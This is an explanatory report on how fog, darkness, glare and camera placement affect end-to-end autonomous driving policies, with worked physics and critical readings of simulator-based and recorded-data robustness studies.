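# How fog, lighting and camera placement affect end-to-end driving policies, and how simulators are used to test it

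## How a learned policy drives from images, and what robustness means

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that takes in camera images, sometimes with other sensor readings, and outputs either steering and pedal commands or a short path for the car to follow. Older self-driving software uses separate programs to detect cars and lane lines, predict where other road users will go, plan, and steer. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) use "end-to-end" only for systems that are differentiable from sensor to plan, which means that training can trace a driving error back through every stage and adjust all the stages together.

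With a learned policy, engineers don't have to decide which features of an image matter. But they also have no list of the features the network relies on, so they can't tell from the code how fog, a low sun or a repositioned camera will affect the driving, and have to test it instead.

### Learning to drive

Most policies start with imitation learning. An expert driver, human or simulated, drives while a computer stores each camera image oᵢ together with the action aᵢ that the driver took. Training then searches for network weights θ that minimise

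Σᵢ ℓ(F(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

where F is the policy and ℓ measures how far its output falls from the driver's action. For Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, the action is a steering angle and an acceleration, and ℓ is the squared steering error plus a weighted squared acceleration error. Nothing in the formula mentions lanes or collisions. The formula also assumes that the image explains what the driver did, and at a junction it doesn't, because the same view can precede a left turn or a right turn. Codevilla and colleagues therefore gave the network an extra input, a command such as "turn right at the next intersection".

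Reinforcement learning trains a policy with a reward instead of a recorded driver. After each action the environment returns a number, and training makes the actions that lead to higher totals more likely. In *CARLA*, the paper that introduced the simulator of that name, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) rewarded speed and progress towards the goal, and penalized collision damage and straying onto the sidewalk or into the oncoming lane. After about 12 days of simulated driving, their policy reached its destination in 7% of trials in traffic. An imitation policy trained on 14 hours of human driving succeeded in 83% under the same conditions. The comparison puts reinforcement learning at some disadvantage, because 12 days is little training for this method and only the imitation policy was trained on artificially varied images.

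Trial and error also includes crashes, so almost all of this work happens in simulation. Training now usually combines imitation with reinforcement learning. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) treats imitation as the source of basic competence and reinforcement learning as a way to refine it towards goals that recorded actions express poorly, such as safety margins.

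Some policies output steering, throttle and brake values for the present instant. Others output waypoints, which are positions the car should reach over the next few seconds, and leave a separate controller to work the wheel and pedals. Direct controls tie the network to one vehicle's handling, while waypoints need the extra controller. Chen and colleagues saw no clear difference in performance. But waypoints are in metres, so the policy has to turn pixels into distances, and that matters when someone moves the camera.

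This line of work goes back to 1988. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes a network with 29 hidden units that took in a 30-by-32-pixel video image and a coarse laser range image. It steered a van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through woods in sunny autumn weather. NVIDIA revived the idea with a system called DAVE-2 in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) and PilotNet in the company's later history, *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020). The system had about 250,000 parameters, learned from about 72 hours of recorded driving, and used images from one front camera to output only steering. Later planners used several cameras, and systems such as UniAD (2023) trained perception, prediction and planning as parts of one network. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the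 work through to vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build the policy on a model that already handles images and text. The model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a current example. It takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes out a reason for its next manoeuvre, and plans about six seconds of path as 64 waypoints. NVIDIA trained it first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

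A VLA's statement that it is slowing for fog doesn't show that it has understood the fog, so a test of driving in fog has to measure the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports tests on four driving VLAs in which changing the meaning of the reasoning moved the path only a little compared with blanking the cameras. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), researchers inserted reasons that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene, and the paths were nearly identical whenever the model still had its images or its motion history. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning raised the consistency between Alpamayo-R1's reasons and its actions by 37%, but a written reason and a path can agree simply because both derive from the same image.

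### When the input changes and the road does not

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a policy was trained on and those it receives in use. For example, a policy might learn to drive a bend at noon in clear weather. On a foggy morning, the bend has the same shape but the pixels in the image are different. Mounting the camera one metre higher also changes the pixels, even at noon in clear weather. Chen and colleagues list changes of weather, daylight and sensor position as cases of one problem. To predict or repair a failure, it is more useful to ask how the change has affected the information in the image than to group these cases together.

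Sometimes the image does not contain the information the policy needs. Fog can reduce a stopped car 80 metres ahead to the same grey as its surroundings, and on a dark street the signal from a pedestrian can fall below the sensor's noise. Training cannot recover this information, so the remedy is to add another sensor or drive more slowly.

In other cases the image contains all the necessary information but looks unfamiliar. Thin haze lowers the contrast of a lane line without hiding it, and a simulator may render asphalt in a texture that no real camera has recorded. A person could still drive without trouble, but a network may fail because it learned to detect the line by a contrast that has changed. The natural remedy is more varied training data. Codevilla and colleagues randomly altered the contrast, brightness and tone of their images and added blur and noise, while keeping the driver's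 action as the correct answer.

They chose not to shift or rotate the images in the same way, because the correct action would then change too. Such changes keep the information in the image but change what its geometry means. With a level camera and a flat road, a point on the ground at distance d appears f·h/d pixels below the horizon, where h is the camera's height and f its focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000 and h = 1.5 metres, a mark 20 metres ahead sits 75 pixels below the horizon. If the camera is raised to 2.5 metres, the same mark sits 125 pixels below, where a mark 12 metres ahead would have appeared at the old height. Inferred widths shrink by the same factor, so a 3.5-metre lane looks 2.1 metres wide. The image still looks sharp and ordinary, but a policy trained at the old height will misread it. Pomerleau had already noted in 1988 that changing the camera's orientation would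 mean collecting an entirely new set of road images.

Real conditions mix these cases. One bank of fog can erase a distant car and merely dull the lane line beside the bonnet.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test the policy predicts a path from recorded driving, and its output never affects what it sees next. The usual measure is displacement error, the distance in metres between planned and recorded positions. Its average over the planned path is the ADE:

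ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖pₜ − p̂ₜ‖

with p̂ₜ the planned position at step t, pₜ the recorded one and T the number of steps. Testers often add a collision rate, the share of cases in which the planned path runs into another road user. Those other road users follow their recorded tracks and cannot react. The method needs no simulator and uses real images, but it penalises any sound choice that the human driver happened not to make. Chen and colleagues give the example of merging into a turning lane, where going now and going a little later may both be fine and the recording contains only one of them.

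In a closed-loop test the policy controls the vehicle, real or simulated, so its own actions determine its later inputs. Here the collision rate counts actual impacts, and route completion is the share of the route that the car covers. The driving score multiplies route completion by a penalty factor below one for each infraction, so a policy that covers 80% of a route and has one collision with a factor of 0.6 scores 80 × 0.6 = 48. On the first version of CARLA's public leaderboard, Chen and colleagues show that the top yearly entry rose from 8.94 to 79.95 out of 100. Different failures can produce the same score. A car that stops halfway without an infraction scores 50, and so does one that finishes the route after an infraction with a factor of 0.5.

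A small steering error shows how the two kinds of test differ. Suppose that on a straight road, at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), a policy steers as if the road were a gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre. After t seconds, the car is off to the side by about v²t²/(2r), which is 11 centimetres after one second, 45 after two and one metre after three. In an open-loop test with three-second plans, this policy has an ADE of about 0.34 metres on every frame, however long the recording runs, because each new frame starts again from the human driver's position.

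In closed loop, nobody puts the car back on its line. After three seconds it is a metre off and points nearly three degrees away from the road's direction, and the next image shows the lane from a position where the human driver seldom was. A policy that has learned to recover steers back, and the bias does little harm. One that hasn't may steer worse from the unfamiliar viewpoint, which makes the next image even less familiar. Both policies can have the same ADE. The literature calls this kind of distribution shift, which the policy causes by its own actions, covariate shift. It can turn a slight misreading in haze into a large driving error.

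The training data therefore has to include examples of recovery. Bojarski and colleagues recorded with an extra camera on each side, warped the images to imitate further shifts and rotations, and paired each image with the steering that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. Codevilla and colleagues found that a similar three-camera setup did not make their policies robust enough. They added disturbances to the steering while a person drove, and trained on the person's corrections but not the disturbances.

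Bojarski and colleagues also built an early closed-loop test from recorded video. Their simulator warped each frame to approximate the view from the position the policy had steered to, and reset the car whenever it strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. Each reset counted as six seconds of human control, so ten resets in 600 seconds meant 90% autonomy. On a typical road drive in New Jersey, the system steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns. The paper gives no separate figures for fog or night, although the training recordings included both. Chen and colleagues recommend closed-loop testing wherever a realistic version exists, though how much open-loop scores reveal about driving remains disputed.

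### Robust driving is not unchanged output

In this report, a policy is robust to a change, such as added fog, if it still drives safely under that change. Adding fog to an image and checking whether the plan stays the same is convenient, but it can be a very poor test of whether the policy drives safely in fog.

Suppose fog limits visibility to 50 metres and a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). With half a second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 65 metres to stop. A policy that produces the same plan in fog as in clear air will score perfectly on stability but hit a stationary lorry. At 20 metres per second, the car needs about 43 metres and stops in time. Yet a three-second plan at that speed ends 15 metres short of the clear-weather plan, so displacement error measured against a clear-weather recording penalises the policy for correctly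 slowing down.

The right response depends on how the change affected the image. If the scene only looks unfamiliar, as in thin haze or an odd rendering style, the plan should stay the same. If the camera has moved, the path in metres should also stay much the same, but the policy must interpret the pixels differently to achieve that. If information has been lost, the policy should slow down and leave more room. A policy can also be too cautious. If it stops in its lane at the first sign of mist, it avoids driving into anything but may well be hit from behind. Readers need both collision rate and route completion to distinguish sensible caution from needless stopping.

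### What a simulator supplies

CARLA, an open-source simulator that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built on the game engine Unreal Engine 4, can run nearly the same traffic once in sun and once in fog, which is impossible on a real street. A server program simulates a virtual town, moves its cars and pedestrians, and renders what the policy's cameras would show. In a closed loop, the policy sends back steering, throttle and brake values, and the server uses them to move the car and render the next image.

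CARLA lets the experimenter control most of the conditions relevant here, including lighting, weather and camera placement. The first release offered 18 combinations of light and weather, made from two sun positions and nine states of cloud, rain and puddles. In the 2017 paper, imitation policies trained in four of these combinations drove almost as well in two new ones. The experimenter can also set the number of cameras and their position, orientation and field of view. CARLA also provides two "pseudo-sensors" that no real car carries. One gives the exact distance to every visible surface, and the other labels each pixel as one of 12 classes, such as road, vehicle or pedestrian.

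For scoring, the simulator logs the force of collisions and the fraction of the car that overlaps the oncoming lane or the sidewalk. It can also report the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, whether or not it is visible. This privileged information is legitimate for scoring, or for training a teacher policy whose driving an image-based policy then imitates. A policy that receives it during the test is not driving from images alone.

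A fixed random seed makes the other cars and pedestrians appear in the same way on each run. But they detect and avoid one another, so once a policy brakes earlier in fog than it did in sunshine, the traffic around it also starts to differ.

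## Fog: what scattering removes from the image and how policies respond

Fog is a cloud of water droplets near the ground. The droplets scatter a lot of visible light and absorb little. Droplets between a camera and a car ahead deflect some of the light coming from the car away from the lens, which makes the car fainter. They also deflect daylight from other directions into the lens, which adds a pale haze to the image. Both effects grow with distance, so fog may barely change the road just in front of the bonnet while hiding a lorry further on.

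### How contrast falls with distance

The usual model gives the brightness I of a pixel as

I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

Here J is the brightness the surface would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog itself, and d is the distance in metres. The transmission t is the fraction of the surface's light that reaches the camera. The scattering coefficient β measures how dense the fog is. Transmission falls exponentially with distance because each metre of fog scatters away the same fraction of the remaining light.

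When a white lane line and the asphalt beside it are the same distance from the camera, fog scales the light from both by the transmission t and adds the same amount, A(1 − t), to each. The difference between them shrinks from J₁ − J₂ to t(J₁ − J₂), so t is also the fraction of contrast that remains.

Visibility V is the distance at which a black object against the horizon keeps 2% of its contrast, a conventional limit for the human eye. Solving exp(−βV) = 0.02 gives V ≈ 3.912/β. Some definitions use 5% instead, which gives V ≈ 3/β. Two testers who both simulate "100 metres of visibility" can therefore use fog densities that differ by 30%.

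With V = 100 metres, β is about 0.039 per metre. An object then keeps about 68% of its contrast at 10 metres and 14% at 50 metres. On a 0 to 255 scale, a lane line that is 120 grey levels brighter than the asphalt in clear air is 81 levels brighter at 10 metres in this fog and 17 at 50.

At 90 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a reaction time of one second needs about 77 metres to stop. It covers 25 metres before the brakes act and 52 after. The 65 metres in the earlier example assumed a reaction time of half a second. At 77 metres, only about 5% of the contrast remains, or 6 grey levels of the original 120. To stop within 50 metres, where 14% remains, the car can travel at no more than about 69 km/h.

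A policy may still detect a large lorry at 5% contrast, because the lorry covers thousands of pixels and the random noise in them averages out. A pedestrian or a thin lane line covers far fewer pixels, so the noise averages out less. The distance at which an object effectively disappears therefore depends on its size and the camera's noise as well as on the fog.

The formula assumes evenly spread fog, daylight, and light that scatters only once on its way to the lens. Real fog drifts in patches, and at night the car's headlights illuminate the droplets just in front of it, so a single value of A no longer describes the light that fog adds to the image.

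### Ways to simulate fog

The most direct method applies the formula to every pixel of a clear image, which requires the distance to whatever each pixel shows. A simulator supplies this distance exactly. For recorded driving, the tester has to get it from lidar, a pair of cameras or a network that estimates depth, and any errors in the distances distort the fog. For example, if the estimated outline of a car is slightly too large, the car gets a thin halo of clearer air that no real fog would produce.

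A cheaper method blends the whole image with white:

I′ = (1 − a)·I + a·W

where W is white and a is the same for every pixel. This needs no distances, but it fades near and far alike. With a = 0.7, everything keeps 30% of its contrast. Fog with a visibility of 100 metres has that transmission at only one distance, about 31 metres. At 10 metres the blend is much too dense, and at 77 metres it leaves a stationary car with six times the contrast it would have in the real fog. A policy that copes with such images can tolerate a washed-out picture. Its ability to drive when distant objects have vanished remains untested.

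CARLA renders fog with its game engine, Unreal. CARLA's *Weather.cpp*, a source file from 2026, loads Unreal's "exponential height fog" component, in which density falls exponentially with height. CARLA's *Python API reference* lists a density from 0 to 100, a distance in metres at which the fog starts, and a falloff that controls how high the fog reaches. With a falloff of zero, fog covers the whole scene. At one it reaches the height of an ordinary building, and above five it lies close to the ground. The default is 0.2. With a high falloff, the fog is thinner in front of a camera on a lorry's roof than in front of one on a car's bumper.

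None of these settings is a visibility in metres. A density of 50 has no fixed meaning outside the simulator, and a start distance above zero leaves a zone of perfectly clear air around the camera, which the scattering formula doesn't allow. But a tester can measure the visibility that the settings produce. With automatic exposure switched off, the tester places a black-and-white panel at two distances d₁ and d₂ inside the fog and records its contrast, C₁ and C₂. Then

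β = ln(C₁/C₂)/(d₂ − d₁)

If the panel keeps 60% of its contrast at 20 metres and 20% at 60 metres, β is 0.027 and the visibility is about 142 metres. Researchers can use the visibility to compare results from CARLA with those from another simulator or a real road.

CARLA's weather settings are also independent of each other. Raising the fog density doesn't change the cloud cover, the height of the sun or the wetness of the road, so the tester has to script realistic combinations. The weather affects only the colour camera, not the vehicle's grip or the other sensors. A simulated lidar therefore measures through fog as if the air were clear, although real fog scatters lidar pulses too.

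### Fog added to recorded driving

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) measured how image changes affect the plans of Alpamayo R1, the model introduced earlier that writes a reason and then plans 64 waypoints. Both researchers work at NVIDIA, which built the model. They ran it on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, first unaltered and then under each of eight changes applied to all cameras at once. Four changes added random noise with a standard deviation of 10, 30, 50 or 70 grey levels. Two multiplied the brightness by 0.4 or 1.6 to imitate dusk and sun glare. The other two added fog with a strength parameter α of 0.3 or 0.7.

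On the unaltered images, the mean displacement error was 2.00 metres over 6.4 seconds. A straight path at the car's current speed had an error of 6.32 metres. The table shows the effect of each change to the images. "Plans moved" is the share of scenes in which the change moved the plan by more than 5 metres on the researchers' measure. In the last two columns, a changed explanation counts as an alarm. "Moved plans flagged" is the share of moved plans that came with a changed explanation, and "false alarms" is the share of unmoved plans that came with one.

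| Change to the image | Rise in mean error (m) | Plans moved | Explanations changed | Moved plans flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 10 | 0.01 | 18.8% | 18.1% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Noise, 30 | 0.07 | 48.5% | 35.0% | 60.1% | 11.3% |
| Noise, 50 | 0.15 | 61.0% | 45.4% | 62.4% | 18.9% |
| Noise, 70 | 0.30 | 70.6% | 52.7% | 63.3% | 27.1% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 0.05 | 51.7% | 39.0% | 63.5% | 12.8% |
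| Brightness × 1.6 | 0.06 | 34.7% | 31.9% | 72.8% | 10.2% |
| Light fog | 0.06 | 18.1% | 16.9% | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Heavy fog | 0.09 | 47.3% | 33.8% | 60.0% | 10.2% |

Heavy fog raised the mean error by only 9 centimetres, or about 4.5%, but it moved nearly half of the plans by more than the threshold. Priyadershi and Frtunikj argue that the average hides a dangerous tail. They describe a deviation above 5 metres as enough to carry a car several lanes off course at highway speed.

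That reading depends on what the 5 metres measures. The paper defines it as the norm of the difference between two whole paths, which is the square root of the sum of the squared distances between them at the 64 waypoints. The results fit this definition and rule out an average distance per waypoint. The mean deviation across all eight changes was about 10.2 metres, but the average distance between two plans can't exceed the sum of their average distances from the recorded path, which is about 4.1 metres. The threshold therefore corresponds to a typical gap of 5/√64, or about 0.6, metres per waypoint.

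A very small change of speed is enough to cross the 5-metre threshold. If the new plan follows the same straight road but drives 0.17 metres per second (0.6 km/h) slower, the gap grows steadily to 1.1 metres after 6.4 seconds, and the norm over all the waypoints reaches 5 metres. A swerve near the end of the path could also produce a norm of 5 metres, so some of the moved plans in the study may well have been dangerous, but the count doesn't show how many. In heavy fog, the count would also include plans that slowed down for a good reason.

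Noise of 10 grey levels, which the researchers match to the ordinary noise of a camera sensor, moved 18.8% of plans and changed 18.1% of explanations. Light fog had slightly less effect, moving 18.1% of plans and changing 16.9% of explanations. A plausible cause of both results is that the model picks each word or word fragment at random from a set of likely ones. The researchers reset the random seed before each run, so identical images give identical outputs, but a tiny difference in the image can still change one choice, and everything after that word may then differ. If so, almost any alteration would move close to a fifth of the plans, and only heavy fog shows an effect beyond that. Running the unaltered images under several seeds would directly measure how much the outputs vary from random sampling alone.

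It is also unclear what kind of fog the researchers applied. They cite a physical scattering model by Narasimhan and Nayar, and equate α = 0.3 with about 500 metres of visibility and α = 0.7 with about 100 metres. The model needs a distance for every pixel, but the paper gives no source for these distances. Reducing visibility from 500 to 100 metres multiplies the scattering coefficient β by five, but 0.7 is only 2.3 times 0.3, so α can't be a scattering coefficient in fixed units. If α is instead the weight of a uniform white blend, a car 77 metres away keeps 30% of its contrast in the "dense fog", and the most important hazard stays visible. Without a stated source of depth, the heavy-fog result is better read as a test on pale, low-contrast images than as a test with distant objects hidden.

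The small rise in mean error is hard to interpret too. Displacement error penalises a plan that slows for fog, as in the earlier braking example. The model also receives the car's recent motion, which fog doesn't alter and which predicts much of the next few seconds. In an open-loop test, a plan that overlooks a stopped car in fog adds only a few metres of displacement error, but on a road it could cause a crash.

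The results by type of scene are more worrying than the average. The error for following another vehicle was the lowest on clean images, at 1.75 metres, but it rose by up to 0.34 metres across the eight changes. The error for stopping at signals rose by up to 0.36 metres. In both, the right speed depends on something specific ahead that the policy has to detect in the camera image and can't infer from the car's past motion.

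Another open-loop benchmark, *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), found a similarly small average effect. Medium-severity fog raised one planner's mean error over three seconds from 0.39 to 0.41 metres and its collision rate from 0.14% to 0.17%, or three more collisions per 10,000 planned paths.

### Changed explanations as a warning

The main claim of *Lost in Fog* is that a changed explanation signals an unreliable plan. In 10,525 of the 15,968 comparisons, the explanation stayed the same word for word and the plan moved by 4.1 metres on average. In the other 5,443, the explanation changed and the plan moved by an average of 21.8 metres, or 5.3 times as far. Per waypoint, this is roughly 0.5 and 2.7 metres. The correlation between the share of changed explanations and the size of the plan changes was 0.99 across the eight types of change and 0.53 scene by scene.

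The second figure matters more for a warning system, which has to work on one scene at a time. The correlation of 0.99 comes from eight averages and mostly shows that stronger alterations change both outputs more often. In heavy fog, the explanation changed for 60% of the moved plans, so the alarm missed the other 40%. In light fog, where fewer plans moved, the alarm caught 76.5% of them.

Random sampling could also account for part of the link between the explanation and the path. A different explanation may be longer or shorter, which changes the random numbers used in the rest of the run. If the model also samples its path, the path can then change for reasons unrelated to fog. Priyadershi and Frtunikj note that the link is a correlation and that text and path may share a common source inside the network. In the counterfactual tests described earlier, altering the stated reasons hardly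 changed the path, which makes a common source more likely than the text influencing the steering.

In one example under heavy noise, the model's explanation no longer mentioned the vehicle it was following and said that nothing nearby needed attention. It expressed no more doubt than the explanation for the clean image, so the text is a poor guide to visibility for a reader who has only the foggy run. The study's alarm also needs the explanation for the clean image, which a car driving in fog would not have. The researchers suggest comparing explanations over successive frames, or training a small network to predict large plan changes from the explanation, but they haven't tested either.

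The researchers also tested whether writing an explanation helps the plan by limiting the same model's text to a single token, or word fragment. Mean error rose from 2.01 to 2.31 metres on clean images and from 2.09 to 2.34 metres in heavy fog. Averaged over the clean images and all eight changes, the error was 11.8% lower with explanations, and the advantage appeared in every condition. The comparison can't show that the reasoning is responsible. NVIDIA trained the model to plan after writing a reason, so cutting the text short puts it in an unfamiliar situation, and the researchers note that they changed the token budget and not only the reasoning.

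The model without explanations had a lower error in light fog than in clear air, 2.22 metres against 2.31. Fog is unlikely to improve driving, and the difference of 0.09 metres is as large as the whole effect of heavy fog in the main experiment. The two experiments also gave different errors for the model with explanations under noise of 30 grey levels, 2.07 and 1.97 metres. Differences of this size seem to arise from details of the run, so a ranking of light fog, darkness and brightness by their effect on mean error means little.

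### Closed-loop driving in fog

In closed-loop tests, fog has sharply reduced the success rate of a plain imitation policy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization for Vision-based Driving Trajectory Generation*, trained policies on recorded driving in Oxford and ran them in CARLA without further training. A plain end-to-end model succeeded in 100% of trials at clear noon but 31% in heavy morning fog, while its average speed rose from 8.6 to 9.9 metres per second. The success rate of a policy trained with their own method, which aims to discard features that predict the right path only in some surroundings, fell from 94% to 79%. These networks were small by current standards, and the results are weak evidence of how a 2026 policy would perform.

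A newer test gives a much milder picture. Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *WZPlanner*, built 76 road-work scenarios in CARLA and ran each on a clear day, in fog at dusk and in a storm at night. They compared their own policy, BF++, with SimLingo, a policy built on a vision-language model that drives from a camera plus motion and position sensors, and with TransFuser++, which also uses lidar. These are the driving scores over the 211 routes that all the policies had completed when the researchers froze the comparison:

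| Policy | Clear day | Fog at dusk | Storm at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF++ with camera and lidar | 68.0 | 63.7 | 61.6 |
| BF++ with camera | 65.8 | 64.1 | 59.0 |
| SimLingo | 60.1 | 59.8 | 57.9 |
| TransFuser++ | 25.2 | 26.5 | 26.4 |

SimLingo lost 0.3 points in fog and the camera version of BF++ lost 1.7. These results are not enough to conclude that current policies can handle fog, because the label "foggy dusk" doesn't specify a visibility and the condition changes the lighting as well as adding fog. TransFuser++ scored so low on a clear day that fog couldn't have reduced its score much.

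For BF++, the speed control probably matters even more. The car's target speed is 8.9 metres per second, about 32 km/h. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, it could stop within about 16 metres. At that distance, fog with a visibility of 100 metres still leaves 55% of the contrast. Braking doesn't rely on the camera either, because both versions use a separate lidar, outside the learned model, to limit their speed when something is ahead. Since CARLA's weather doesn't affect lidar, this safeguard presumably worked as well in fog as in sunshine. The scores therefore show that BF++ could navigate a foggy work zone, but not whether it could have spotted an obstacle in time from images alone.

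SimLingo has its own speed control and no lidar, so its stable score is better evidence that a camera policy can tolerate some fog, though it is hard to say how much better. When Sahu and colleagues resampled their road layouts to estimate the uncertainty, the five-point lead of BF++ with lidar over SimLingo had a 95% interval of −2.9 to +13.0, so gaps of one or two points between weathers could easily be due to chance. BF++ lost 4.3 points in fog with lidar and 1.7 in the camera version, even though CARLA's fog does not affect lidar.

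A test that isolates fog would repeat the same routes at the same time of day at several measured visibilities, with speeds high enough that the stopping distance extends to where fog obscures the road. It would report collisions and average speed at each visibility.

Real fog is harder to study because researchers can't schedule it. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) covers more than 48 hours of driving over several months, and its closed-loop runs in natural conditions include mud on the windshield, raindrops, glare, wet roads and heavy cloud, but no fog. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) uses data from real fog, rain and snow, but it tests how well vision-language models understand what is happening, and a model that describes a scene correctly may still drive unsafely. Crashes, including those of Teslas in reduced visibility, also provide evidence, but there is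 seldom a matching drive in clear air to compare them with.

### Correcting the image before it reaches the policy

One way to handle fog is to clean up the image without changing the policy. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six standard filters: a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving edges, two sizes of Gaussian blur, two sizes of median filter, and JPEG compression. In fog, the deviation from the clean-image plan was 21.1 metres without a filter and between 20.3 and 21.2 metres with one. Averaged over the tested conditions, the filters reduced the deviation by 0.3 to 0.7 metres, and none of the reductions was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

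This is unsurprising for fog, because fog leaves too little contrast, while five of the filters smooth the image and the sixth discards fine detail. None of the six is designed to reverse the scattering, so the experiment doesn't test dehazing.

With the filters, deviations in the plan that had been above 30 metres fell by 9.8 metres on average, and those that had been below 10 metres rose by 7.9. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a system should apply filters only when the image is badly degraded. But the same pattern would appear if the filters only changed the plans at random, because when variable measurements are repeated under slightly different conditions, the largest tend to shrink and the smallest tend to grow. A fair test would use the image to decide when to filter, before anyone has seen the deviation.

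Dehazing, by contrast, solves the scattering formula for the clear-air brightness:

J = A + (I − A)/t

In principle, this recovers the original image if the software can estimate A and the transmission t at each pixel, but dividing by t multiplies the camera's noise along with the contrast. With a visibility of 100 metres, both grow by a factor of about 7 at 50 metres and 20 at 77 metres. The lane line that had faded to a difference of 6 grey levels returns to 120, but noise of 2 levels grows to about 40, so the line is no easier to distinguish from the noise than before. Dehazing can make nearby parts of the image look familiar again, which may help a policy trained in clear weather, but it can't restore a distant car whose signal the camera never recorded.

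Another approach is to give the policy extra information. In *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to merge an ordinary image with an infrared image of the heat that objects give off. The result has the format of a normal colour image, so an existing policy can use it without retraining. They report that this makes closed-loop driving significantly more robust. But fog also weakens infrared light, by an amount that depends on the droplets and the wavelength, so the benefit will vary from one fog to another.

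Test-time adaptation adjusts the policy to degraded input after training, instead of changing the image. *RoboDriveVLM* reports that its version halved a combined measure of path error under corruption and cut a similar measure of collisions by 31%. However, it adapted the model on part of the test data before the evaluation began, which a car driving into a fog bank could not do. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports closed-loop results for five policies, all of which improved their driving scores. The share of routes with a collision fell from 70% to 40% for TransFuser++, a difference of three routes out of ten. Where several configurations were available, the paper reports the best result. The closed-loop tests used strong random noise and no fog. Random noise leaves the average brightness of a distant car unchanged, so a network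 can learn to average out the noise, but in dense fog the car's brightness merges with the background, which leaves the network much less to adapt to.

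## Darkness, glare and exposure

At night, too little light reaches the camera, while a low sun or an oncoming headlight can deliver more than the sensor can record. Cameras handle both conditions by adjusting exposure time, gain and tone mapping, and each adjustment changes the image the policy receives.

### From light to pixels

A camera sensor is a grid of cells that convert light into electric charge. Each cell collects charge for as long as the exposure lasts. The camera then multiplies the signal by a gain, turns it into a number and compresses that number into the 0 to 255 range of an ordinary image.

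Photons arrive at random. A cell that collects N photons on average will vary from one exposure to the next with a standard deviation of √N, so its signal-to-noise ratio is

N/√N = √N

With 10,000 photons the signal-to-noise ratio is 100, and with 100 photons it is 10. Suppose a pedestrian's coat is 10% darker than the wall behind it. At 10,000 photons the coat differs from the wall by 1,000 photons, which is ten times the noise. At 100 photons it differs by only 10, which is equal to the noise. The camera's electronics also add noise, which matters mostly in the dark, when the signal is weak.

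Raising the gain brightens the image but multiplies the noise as well, so the coat is no easier to see. A longer exposure helps because it collects more photons, but it also smears anything that moves across the image. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels on a car driving at 15 metres per second, a post 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side moves across the image at about 450 pixels per second. It smears across about 2 pixels in a 5-millisecond exposure and 13 or 14 in a 30-millisecond one.

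A cell can also saturate, which means that once it is full, it outputs the same maximum value however much more light arrives. Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest signal a sensor can record and the faintest detectable above the noise. A cell that holds 10,000 photons' worth of charge and has a noise floor of 5 has a dynamic range of 2,000 to 1. A headlight can be more than 100,000 times as bright as a dark coat beside it, so an exposure short enough to keep the headlight below saturation would collect less than one photon from the coat.

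*ISETHDR* (2024) simulates driving scenes from the light source to the sensor. It finds that the combination of low light and high dynamic range makes night driving difficult for driver assistance systems. In its simulations, a split-pixel sensor, which pairs a sensitive and a less sensitive detector in each pixel, reduced the problems caused by headlight flare and tunnels. A sensor design with extra unfiltered cells helped in low light. Two cars with the same policy but different sensors may therefore differ quite a lot in how well they detect their surroundings at night.

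The last step is tone mapping, which fits the sensor's range into 256 levels and usually gives more of those levels to the shadows. A typical curve takes the light value as a fraction of the maximum and raises it to the power 1/2.2. A surface at 1% of the maximum then gets level 31, compared with level 3 under linear scaling.

### Why a darkened image is not a night image

The simplest test of darkness multiplies every pixel value in a daytime image by a number such as 0.4. Because of the tone curve, this corresponds to about 13% of the original light. A sensor cell that collects 10,000 photons in the daytime image has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. If it collected only 13% of those photons, the ratio would fall to 36. In the filtered image the ratio stays at 100, because the filter shrinks signal and noise together.

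A street under lamps can receive thousands of times less light than the same street at noon. The camera responds with a long exposure and a high gain, so a real night image may well be brighter than a daytime image darkened by a filter, but it has grain and blur in place of detail. A policy that tolerates the filter has shown only that it can handle a change of tone. The small effects of darkening and brightening in *Lost in Fog*, five or six centimetres of mean error, are therefore evidence that the policy tolerates changes in tone, not that it can handle real night images.

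Night also changes where the light comes from. *Nighttime Autonomous Driving Scene Reconstruction with Physically-Based Gaussian Splatting* (2026) defines its night scenes by a dim sky and sharp local sources such as headlights and street lamps. Headlights reflect off a wet road as bright streaks where there is no object. The car's own lamps cast shadows that move as it drives, and a filter cannot create these shadows from a daytime image. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) lists underexposure, noise, weaker colour and motion blur as effects of low light on sensors. Multiplying an image by 0.4 reproduces only the underexposure.

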